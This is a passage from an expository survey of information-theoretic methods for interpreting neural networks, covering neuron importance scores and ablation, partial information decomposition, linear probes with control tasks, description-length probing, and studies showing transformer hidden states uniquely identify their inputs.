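Mutual information is hard to estimate mainly in high dimensions, and a single neuron's activation has only one. If a researcher records only whether the neuron is on or off, a few thousand labelled images are enough to count how often it is on for each class. The resulting estimate is reliable, but it may still be a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on the neuron. From 2018 several groups tested this by removing units and checking how the errors changed, much as Kamimura had done with his "principal" units.

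### Three scores for a unit

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, compared three scores for a unit with activation T, where Y is the class of the image. The simplest is the unit's entropy H(T). A unit can vary a great deal and still track something irrelevant to the task, so the second score is its mutual information with the class. This is an average of divergences, one for each class:

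I(T;Y) = Σ p(y) D(p(t|y) ‖ p(t))

Each divergence compares the unit's activity for class y with its activity over all images. The third score, Kullback-Leibler selectivity, is the largest of these divergences instead of their average:

max over y of D(p(t|y) ‖ p(t))

The scores can rank units quite differently. With ten equally common classes and a unit that is either on or off, they are, in bits:

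| The unit is on for | Entropy | Mutual information | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| one class only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| five of the ten classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| half the images of every class | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron that perfectly detects one class has the highest possible selectivity but carries less than half a bit of information about an image's class. This is because it is off for nine images in ten, and being off rules out only one class.

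### Removing units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, first asked how much networks depend on single units. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can only memorise shuffled labels. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training data. In convolutional networks, they treated the whole output of one filter as a unit. The networks trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy considerably faster. Morcos and colleagues had expected this because memorised labels need a longer description than a rule does, so they should take up more of the network, and removing random units should be more likely to destroy some of what it has learned.

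The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labelled data, the five that generalised best withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between robustness to removal and test accuracy was 0.914.

Predicting which units matter was harder. Morcos and colleagues used a selectivity index that compares a unit's average activation for its strongest class with its average for all other classes:

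(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The selectivity index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. In a network trained on digits, the rank correlation between a unit's index and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. A unit's mutual information with the class was also generally a poor predictor of the damage.

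Batch normalisation, which standardises the inputs to units during training, made networks more robust to the removal of units. It also lowered the units' selectivity and raised their mutual information with the class, which suggests that it leads units to carry some information about many classes. (Neurons that respond to several unrelated things later became a central problem for mechanistic interpretability.) Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may be harmful, and that explaining a network through them may be misleading.

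### Why the scores fail across a whole network

Amjad and colleagues checked this with fully connected networks. The networks for digits and for FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, had two hidden layers of 100 units each. The networks for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. The units were either ReLU or sigmoid, whose output rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. For each setting, Amjad and colleagues averaged the results over 50 networks with different initial weights, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

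They reduced each activation to one bit, which recorded whether a ReLU unit was above 0 or a sigmoid unit above 0.5. Finer bins hardly changed the rankings of the units. They scored every unit on images outside the training set, then removed more and more units, starting from the lowest or the highest score, and measured the error on test images. They removed many units because large networks have so much duplication that losing one rarely makes a difference.

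In a ranking across all the units of a digit network, removing the units with the least information about the class did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but much greater in those trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The least informative units therefore seemed to be among the most valuable.

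Differences between layers explain this. Mutual information and selectivity generally rise with depth, so the lowest scores in the network belong mostly to first-layer units. All later layers depend on the general features these units provide, while the second layer has many informative units that the network can do without. The rise with depth does not violate the data processing inequality, which limits the information in a whole layer. A single unit can carry more information about the label than any unit before it because it combines several of them.

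Within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing units with high mutual information or selectivity usually did more damage than random removal, and removing units with low mutual information usually did less. Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship holds within each group but reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose removing first-layer units with 0.1 and 0.2 bits of mutual information lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, and removing second-layer units with 0.5 and 0.6 bits lowers it by 1 and 2 points. In each layer, removing the more informative unit does more damage, but across all four units, information and damage are negatively related.

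Even within a layer, the scores bore little relation to the damage caused by removing units when the network used sigmoid units or batch normalisation. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring units before the network could no longer classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full performance. The scores do not reveal such duplication, because two identical units get the same high score. Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi (2018), in *Dissecting Deep Learning Networks*, used the mutual information between single convolutional filters and the labels to look for redundant and ineffective filters. A low value can reveal an ineffective filter, but they also had to inspect the filters' outputs by eye to recognise a redundant one.

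### Damage to a single class

Overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity predicted its largest loss on any single class reasonably well, but did not predict the loss in overall accuracy.

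Zhou and colleagues then repeatedly removed the unit in that layer whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way cut accuracy on the class by more than 40% on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. They call these units the "most informative" for the class, but they chose them by the drop in accuracy, not by an information score. The experiment therefore shows that a class can depend on a few units, but not that mutual information would find them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise describes some units that matter for most classes, some that matter only for particular classes, and some that matter for none.

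Removing units shows what a trained network relies on, which may differ from what it needed to learn. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added the selectivity index to the training objective to raise or lower it. Lowering it raised the test accuracy of one image network by over 2%. In a CIFAR-10 network, they reduced average selectivity about twentyfold, to almost zero, and lost only about 2% in accuracy. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Networks can therefore largely do without class-selective units if they train without them, even though AlexNet, once trained, needed its bed unit to recognise bedrooms.

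### Information that units carry together

The small XOR network shows another reason single-unit scores mislead. When its OR unit is off, the input is 00 and the label is certainly 0. When the unit is on, three inputs remain, two of them with label 1, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The OR unit is on three quarters of the time, so it carries 1 − ¾ · 0.918 = 0.31 bits about the label. By symmetry, the AND unit also carries 0.31 bits. These add up to 0.62 bits, but the two units together carry the full 1 bit. Amjad and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the label is the exclusive-or of two units that each carry no information about it on their own, so any ranking by single-unit information would discard both.

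Information that several units carry together and none carries alone is called synergy. Redundancy is information that one can get from either of two units. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information in a group of variables into such parts, a method now known as partial information decomposition. For two units it has four terms:

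I(T₁;Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(T₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₂

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives synergy minus redundancy, which is 0.38 bits for the OR/AND layer. Ordinary information theory can't determine all four unknowns from three equations, so one of the terms needs its own definition.

Williams and Beer defined redundancy by calculating how much information each unit provides about each value of the label, taking the smaller amount for each value, and averaging over the values. The OR and AND units each provide 0.21 bits about label 0 and 0.42 bits about label 1. All 0.31 bits that each unit provides on average are therefore redundant, neither unit has any unique information, and the synergy is 0.69 bits.

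This definition compares amounts of information regardless of whether the content is the same. If the units are two independent fair coins and the target is the pair of results, it gives 1 bit of redundancy, although neither coin reveals anything about the other. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the definition does not fully capture redundancy, and researchers have since proposed many alternatives.

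One alternative, called shared exclusions, considers someone who learns only that at least one of the two units has its actual value. For the input 00, this means that OR is off or AND is off, which leaves 00, 01 and 10. Only one of these has the correct label, so its probability drops from ½ to ⅓, a change of −0.585 bits. The same happens for 11. For 01 and 10 the statement excludes nothing. The average, −0.292 bits, is the redundancy. The two definitions describe the same four-row table in very different ways:

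| Definition | Redundancy | Unique, each unit | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.311 | 0 | 0.689 |
| Shared exclusions | −0.292 | 0.604 | 0.085 |

In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that no definition of the parts can keep three properties of ordinary information at once. The first is that no part is negative, and the second is that renaming a variable's values changes nothing. The third is the chain rule, under which redundancy about a pair of target variables equals redundancy about the first variable plus redundancy about the second given the first.

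Two independent coins, A and B, are enough to show the conflict. Let the target consist of A and the exclusive-or of A and B. If we count A first, the coins share no information about it, because B has no information about A. Once A is known, coin A adds nothing about the exclusive-or, so the coins again share nothing and the total is 0. If we count the exclusive-or first, the coins share nothing about it, because neither coin alone has any information about it. But once the exclusive-or is known, each coin fully determines A, so the coins share 1 bit and the total is 1. The total should not depend on the order of the parts. Researchers still do not agree on which properties to give up.

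### Decomposing trained networks

The number of terms also grows extremely fast, because with more units there are redundancies between synergies, such as information available either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together. Five units give 7,579 terms, and six give over 7.8 million. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues therefore built a digit-recognition network with three successive layers of only five units each in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022). Like Lorenzen and colleagues, they rounded activations inside the network so that the mutual information was well defined.

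Each term's information requires some minimum number of units. The average of these minimums, weighted by the size of each term, is the layer's "representational complexity". It is 1 if all the information can be obtained from single units and 5 if none can be obtained without all five. Complexity fell during training and from each layer to the next, and came close to 1 in later layers. The small final layers of a CIFAR-10 network showed the same trend after an initial plateau. This fits Amjad and colleagues' finding that single units become more informative with depth.

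However, the values depend on how redundancy is defined. The complexity of the OR/AND layer is 1.08 under shared exclusions, the definition Ehrlich and colleagues used, but would be 1.69 under Williams and Beer's definition. When Ehrlich and colleagues applied a different kind of decomposition to their digit network, complexity no longer fell from layer to layer.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid choosing a definition by calculating only summaries that are the same under all of them. One is the sum of the single-unit values divided by the joint information, which is 0.62 for the OR/AND layer. This ratio is the average number of single units that provide a given piece of the information, so a value below 1 indicates synergy, provided that no term is negative. Another summary is the sum of the information lost by removing each unit in turn, divided by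 the joint information. It is 1.38 for the OR/AND layer, because removing either unit loses 0.69 bits. The number of quantities to estimate grows only in proportion to the number of units, and Gutknecht and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers. But one of those quantities is the joint information, and estimating it for a wide layer again runs into the sampling problems of high dimensions.

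In language models, researchers have mostly decomposed the information carried by pairs of components. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They recorded the magnitude of each head's output at every token while a model wrote 100-token answers. For each pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the pair's activity carries about its own later activity. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern between its experts, subnetworks of which only some are active for each token. In published training snapshots of Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually.

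Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to redundant heads lowered it least. Fine-tuning only the more synergistic half of a small Qwen model's heads by reinforcement learning improved the model more than fine-tuning only the redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of half made no significant difference.

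These experiments show that the ranking finds heads that matter, but not that they matter because of their synergy. The ranking covers the whole model and puts middle-layer heads at the top, so comparing those heads with random ones from all layers mixes the effects of synergy and depth, as in the whole-network rankings of Amjad and colleagues. Comparing heads within the same layer would separate the two. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that the result concerns only pairs, and that the theory does not determine which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use. The target here was the heads' own future activity, so the synergy values do not show what the heads represent about the text.

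Other work uses the same terms more loosely. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) uses scores for visual and language information to sort the attention heads of models that process both images and text. It labels heads with negligible total information "redundant" and most of the others "synergy heads", whereas Williams and Beer's decomposition uses "redundant" for information that several sources share.

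## Probes as a replacement for mutual information, from 2016

In October 2016, five months before the first information plane plots of trained networks appeared, Alain and Bengio rejected mutual information as a measure of what a layer contributes, because it ignores how easily the answer can be read from the layer. They compared a picture of a lion with a hex dump, which prints an image file's bytes as letters and digits. The hex dump contains no less information, but a person would notice the lion in time to escape only by looking at the picture.

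They therefore asked how well a linear classifier, which they called a probe, can predict the label from a layer's activations t:

q(y|t) = softmax(Wt + b)

Each row of the matrix W gives one class a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and b adds a constant. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 88% and 12%. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. This training problem has no suboptimal local minima, so the result does not depend on the probe's starting weights. The last step of an image classifier is also a linear classifier of this kind, so a probe on an earlier layer measures how well the network could classify images if that step came directly after that layer.

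In the XOR network, the input and the hidden layer each have 1 bit of mutual information with the label, but the measure differs between them when the probe is linear. No weighted sum of the two input bits separates the labels, and the best linear probe on the input always gives each label a probability of one half, so the measure is 0 bits. In the hidden layer, the OR unit minus the AND unit equals the label, so a linear probe can bring the measure arbitrarily close to 1 bit.

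### Readings from image networks

One of the first tests used an untrained network with 32 layers and two classes of input that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The probes' error rose from zero on the raw input as successive random layers mixed up the classes. In an untrained convolutional network for MNIST, the error instead fell from 8% to 2% across the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU step. Random weights cannot add information about the digits, but they can rearrange the images so that a linear classifier separates them better. A good probe score is therefore evidence that the network has learned something only if the same probe does worse on an untrained copy.

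In the trained MNIST network, the probe's error fell at almost every step. Alain and Bengio later found the same pattern in two large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers, rising only once, by one percentage point. In Inception v3, it also fell gradually with depth. Alain and Bengio found this steady decline surprising because the training objective requires only the last layer to be linearly separable.

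Part of the trend comes from how they kept the probes small. Some early layers of Inception v3 have so many activations that a single probe would take up several gigabytes, so each probe received 1,000 activations chosen at random. That is a quarter of a layer with 4,000 activations, but about 0.2% of one with 426,320. In ResNet-50, they reduced each filter's output to its average over the image. Averaging the input pixels in this way leaves three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, while averaging the last block's output leaves 2,048.

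Probes also helped find faults. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

### Control tasks

Researchers can train a probe to detect any labelled property, including ones the network was never trained on. In language models, they used probes mainly to look for grammar. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so the probe, rather than the network, may have learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the problem, points out that nobody credits a camera with learning to classify images just because a network can learn to do so from its pictures.

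Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and attached it to every occurrence of that word. "Cat" might always count as an adverb and "the" always as a past-tense verb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

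| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe with 1,000 hidden units gained 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so its small gain on the real tags may come from memorising words. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but using fewer hidden units or less training data did. However, when the task was to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% and one without reached 89.0%, which suggests that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

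Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for parts of speech, and the linear probe also scores 0.6 points higher on the first layer. But its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer is closer to the input words, so the probe may score higher there because it has easier access to each word's identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* says the result reopens the question but does not confirm this explanation. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

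### Why the best probe might be the right one

Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with the preference for simple probes. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much a representation T tells us about a property Y, then a probe is an estimator of I(T;Y). Every probe gives a lower bound on I(T;Y), so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new text gives the best estimate, and limiting the probe's size can only make the estimate worse. They therefore saw no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the property.

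They also objected to penalising memorisation, because memorisation is part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a look-up table that returns the tag each word had in the training data, and the most common tag for unknown words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising tags. Because every occurrence of a word has the same random tag, control tasks also lack the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

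Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by splitting the cross-entropy into three terms:

CE(q) = H(Y) − I(T;Y) + E[D(p(·|t) ‖ q(·|t))]

A low cross-entropy can come from a large second term, which means an informative representation, or from a small third term, which means a probe that has learned the task well. The third term is never negative, so a low cross-entropy on new text always requires an informative representation. But if the same kind of probe does better on one layer than on another, either term could be the cause, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

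### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. Instead of randomising the labels, they changed the representation. A control function c takes a word's vector from BERT, identifies the word, and replaces the vector with one that is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information lost in this step:

gain = I(T;Y) − I(c(T);Y) = H(Y|c(T)) − H(Y|T)

If a word is a noun in half of its uses and a verb in the other half, its fixed vector leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the tag. If the context always determines the tag, a perfect probe could predict it from BERT's vector with no uncertainty, so the gain for that word is 1 bit. The estimated gain can still be negative.

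Zhu and Rudzicz showed that selectivity calculated from cross-entropies instead of accuracies has almost the same error as the estimated gain. Both errors are a difference between two divergences, one for the real task and one for the control, plus terms that do not depend on the representation. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria in English, French and Spanish and reported that the rankings agreed well, although the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. They considered this high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly, but that is better evidence that all these rankings are unstable than that the two criteria agree.

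### BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues applied their method to the multilingual version of BERT in Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with different numbers of layers and other settings, chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. The main control used fastText, a set of fixed word vectors learned from large amounts of text. The results for parts of speech in five of the languages, in bits, were:

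| Language | Entropy of the tags | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

BERT beat the control in Korean, English, Czech, Marathi and Urdu, but not in the other six languages. Most of the information needed to tag a word's part of speech is in the word itself, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that tagging is not a very informative test of what a language model represents.

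The second task, which depends more on context, was to name the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as a verb and its subject. BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages. The gain was largest in English, where fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45. Pimentel and colleagues describe this as at most 12% more information, measured as a share of the labels' total entropy of 4.48 bits. BERT also removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText had left.

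Their second control shows how far such estimates are from true mutual information. They gave each word its own arbitrary vector, which started as random numbers and was trained along with the probe. That vector identifies the word, and the fastText vector is a function of the word, so the arbitrary vector must contain at least as much information about any property. But in every language and on both tasks, the probes left more uncertainty with the arbitrary vectors than with fastText (0.64 versus 0.39 bits for English parts of speech). This happens because a probe with limited training data gets closer to the true probabilities with some representations than with others, which also explains the negative gains in the table.

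### No more syntax than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues then proved that, with perfect probes, the experiment would reveal nothing about BERT. Let S be a sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors that the model computes from it. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the model has an inverse, and

I(S;Y) ≥ I(BERT(S);Y) ≥ I(BERT⁻¹(BERT(S));Y) = I(S;Y)

As with re-coding a layer, neither the model nor its inverse can add information, so all the terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe's gain would be the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself, which depends on the language, not the model. The proof does not depend on training, so it applies equally to an untrained network with random weights that also keeps sentences distinct.

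The first inequality needs no special assumption, so BERT's representation contains no more information than the sentence. The claim that it contains no less assumes that each sentence has a unique vector. Pimentel and colleagues called this assumption mild because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so the probability of two sentences sharing a vector would be zero. This would prove uniqueness if the vectors were drawn at random, but a network calculates them by a fixed rule. For example, a network that ignores word order gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector, even though it has just as many possible vectors available.

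The 2025 theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues closes this gap for decoder-only transformers, but uniqueness is still only a plausible assumption for BERT. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, and it does not rule out deliberate collisions, such as those created by giving two words the same input vector.

The theorem also supports a slightly different version of Pimentel and colleagues' result. They assumed that a single word's vector identifies the whole sentence, but in a decoder-only model, a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. In "love is blind", for example, the vector for "love" cannot reflect the two words that show it to be a noun. The equality still holds for all of a sentence's vectors together, or for the last one alone.

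Computers store numbers with limited precision, which both proofs ignore. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten prompts with the most similar internal states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. They found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also found none in their tests of models with weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in the last-token states of Llama-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

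Recovering the text is a stricter test than showing that the information is there. The exact method of Nikolaou and colleagues uses the states at every position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer. For each position, they adjusted a free input vector until the model produced nearly the observed state, then tested the real tokens closest to that vector. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps. Nikolaou and colleagues' method recovered every prompt in their comparison and was 27 to 47 times faster.

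The slower method failed when its search did not find the correct token. A wrong token produces a state that visibly differs from the observed one, so Słowikowski and Majewski could detect errors without seeing the original text. The theorem implies that the last token's state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient exact method for that case to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) studies how much of the text can be recovered from this single state. Nikolaou and colleagues say that when a probe fails on such a model, it is not because the information is missing.

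### Why scores peak in the middle layers

In many models, a probe's score rises over the early layers and falls again before the end. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports this for linear probes in six language models. The probes' accuracy starts at chance, peaks between 21% and 52% of the way through the model, and then drops by 7 to 12 percentage points. A probe's estimate falls short of the mutual information by the divergence between the true probabilities and those the probe predicts, so the estimate can rise from one layer to the next even though the data processing inequality prevents the mutual information from rising.

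Suppose that every layer contains 5 bits of information about some property, and that the best linear probe falls short of the true probabilities by 3 bits in the first layer, 1 bit in the middle layer and 2 bits in the last. The estimates are then 2, 4 and 3 bits, although the amount of information is the same in every layer.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, tested this explanation on a 24-layer speech model. The task was to identify which of 76 words a short recording contained. The linear probe's estimate was highest in the middle layers. They then used larger probes on the same layers, including one with 1,000 hidden units and one made of all the model's remaining layers, retrained for the task. The retrained layers gave the highest estimate and the linear probe the lowest. All these estimates are lower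 bounds, so the highest is the closest to the true value. Much of the information that the linear probe missed in the later layers was therefore still there, in a form it could not use. The estimate from the retrained layers dropped steeply only near the end of the model, where few layers remained to retrain.

The shape of the curve also depended on the task. For phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, the linear estimate did not peak in the middle. When Choi and colleagues made the word task easier by dropping words with few examples, the peak gradually flattened. The layer with the best score can therefore change with the probe and the difficulty of the task, even in the same model.

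They proposed the margin d, the gap between the scores of two classes, as a measure of how good a representation is for a linear probe. For two equally common classes that a linear classifier can separate, they proved that the error of the estimate is less than e⁻ᵈ. However, a probe can widen this gap by scaling up its weights. Without a limit on the weights, the error can therefore approach zero for any layer whose classes are linearly separable, however close together the classes are.

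In Llama-3-8B, linear probes on the middle layers are the best at predicting whether a statement is true, and a probe on layer 12 with some preprocessing reached 94% accuracy on new statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the information later "either gets lost or can no longer be separated linearly". By the theorem about decoder-only models, the final state still identifies the prompt, and with it the statement, so the information must still be there in a form that can't be separated linearly.

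Alain and Bengio's image classifiers had no such peak, probably because the probes predicted the same labels that training had made linearly separable in the last layer. A language model's last layer is trained to predict the next token, which does not require truth or grammar to stay in a linear form. A peak also does not show that the model uses the property at that layer. Researchers later addressed that question by changing the activations.

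### Information for a reader who has to learn

In a second paper, two members of the 2020 team called their earlier conclusion "rather unintuitive". Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, traced it to the assumption that the reader already knows the true probability of every tag given every representation. They replaced this ideal reader with one who starts with some beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples. The information in the representation is then the reduction in the reader's average surprise at new labels:

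I_N(T→Y) = CE_N(Y) − CE_N(Y|T)

The value can be negative. Suppose a reader who has seen no examples believes that two independent fair coins match two thirds of the time. Without seeing the first coin, the reader's average surprise at the second is 1 bit. After seeing it, the surprise is 0.585 bits when the coins match and 1.585 bits when they differ, or 1.085 on average. The first coin therefore provides −0.085 bits. A reader who ignored it would get 0, so discarding data can increase this kind of information, and the data processing inequality no longer holds. A language model's processing can also increase it, as one would expect, by putting a sentence into a form from which the reader learns faster.

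Pimentel and Cotterell plotted the value against the number of examples for parts of speech and grammatical relations. With very few examples, BERT's vectors were worse than no representation because the probes overfitted. With the large English data set, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, provided the most information. As the number of examples grows to infinity, the value approaches the true mutual information if the reader's initial beliefs do not rule out the true probabilities. All lossless representations then score the same and differ only in how many examples the reader needs to approach that score, which codelength summarizes in a single number. If the initial beliefs do rule out the true probabilities, the value instead approaches V-information, which depends on the predictors available to the reader.

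## Description length and usable information, from 2020

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts labels, but not how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring codelength instead, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations.

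Suppose a sender has the activations and labels of many words, and a receiver has only the activations. If both had the same probe q, the sender could use short codes for labels to which q assigns high probability and long codes for the others. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a label to which q assigns probability p, so the total is the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the words. But the receiver does not have the probe, because training it requires the labels. The sender must therefore send the probe too, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send.

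### The online code

One solution is never to send the probe at all. Sender and receiver agree in advance on its design, its random starting weights and its training procedure, so that the same data always produces the same probe on both sides. They then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits a small first block with a code that treats all K labels as equally likely, at log₂ K bits per label.
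2. Both sides train a probe on this block.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the second block.
4. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, use it for the next block, and continue until the receiver has all the labels.

If the first block has n₁ labels, the total is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ(block i + 1)

Here qᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i, and qᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability it gives to the correct labels of the next block. As an example, take 800 binary labels and two layers, A and B:

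| Block | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Last 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| All 800 | | 230 | | 350 |

The final probe performs equally well on both layers, so an ordinary evaluation would give them the same score. Layer B has a longer code because its probe needed more examples to reach that performance. If the receiver had had the final probe from the start, sending all 800 labels would have taken 80 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remaining 150 bits for layer A and 270 bits for layer B as the code length of the probe.

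### The variational code

The other solution is to send the probe's weights first and then the labels. At full precision, the weights would take far more bits than they could save. Voita and Titov's main probe has about 2 million weights, which take about 66 million bits at 32 bits each, while their 950,028 labels take only 5.2 million bits without any probe.

The variational code saves most of this by giving each weight a probability distribution instead of an exact value. If a weight can vary a good deal without harming the predictions, it needs few digits. With α as a distribution over the weights that both sides agreed on beforehand and β as the distribution after training, the codelength is

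L = D(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ q(y|t)]

The first term is the description length of the weights, and the second is the description length of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β. Training minimises the sum, and the version that Voita and Titov used also removes units that add more to the first term than they take off the second. Training therefore determines the size of the probe, which Hewitt and Liang had to choose by hand.

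The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds that the code suits neural networks because nobody knows how a network's number of weights relates to its effective complexity.

### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested codelength on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word of the vocabulary has a random part-of-speech tag. The representations came from ELMo, whose layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The online codelengths below are in kilobits:

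| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real | Codelength, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but encoding the random tags takes more than five times as many bits, about 0.56 per word compared with 0.10 for the real tags. Under the variational code, the probe starts with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and training kept 55 and 35 of these units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The random tags need more bits and more units because the probe has to learn the tag of each new word separately, whereas a few regularities cover most real tags.

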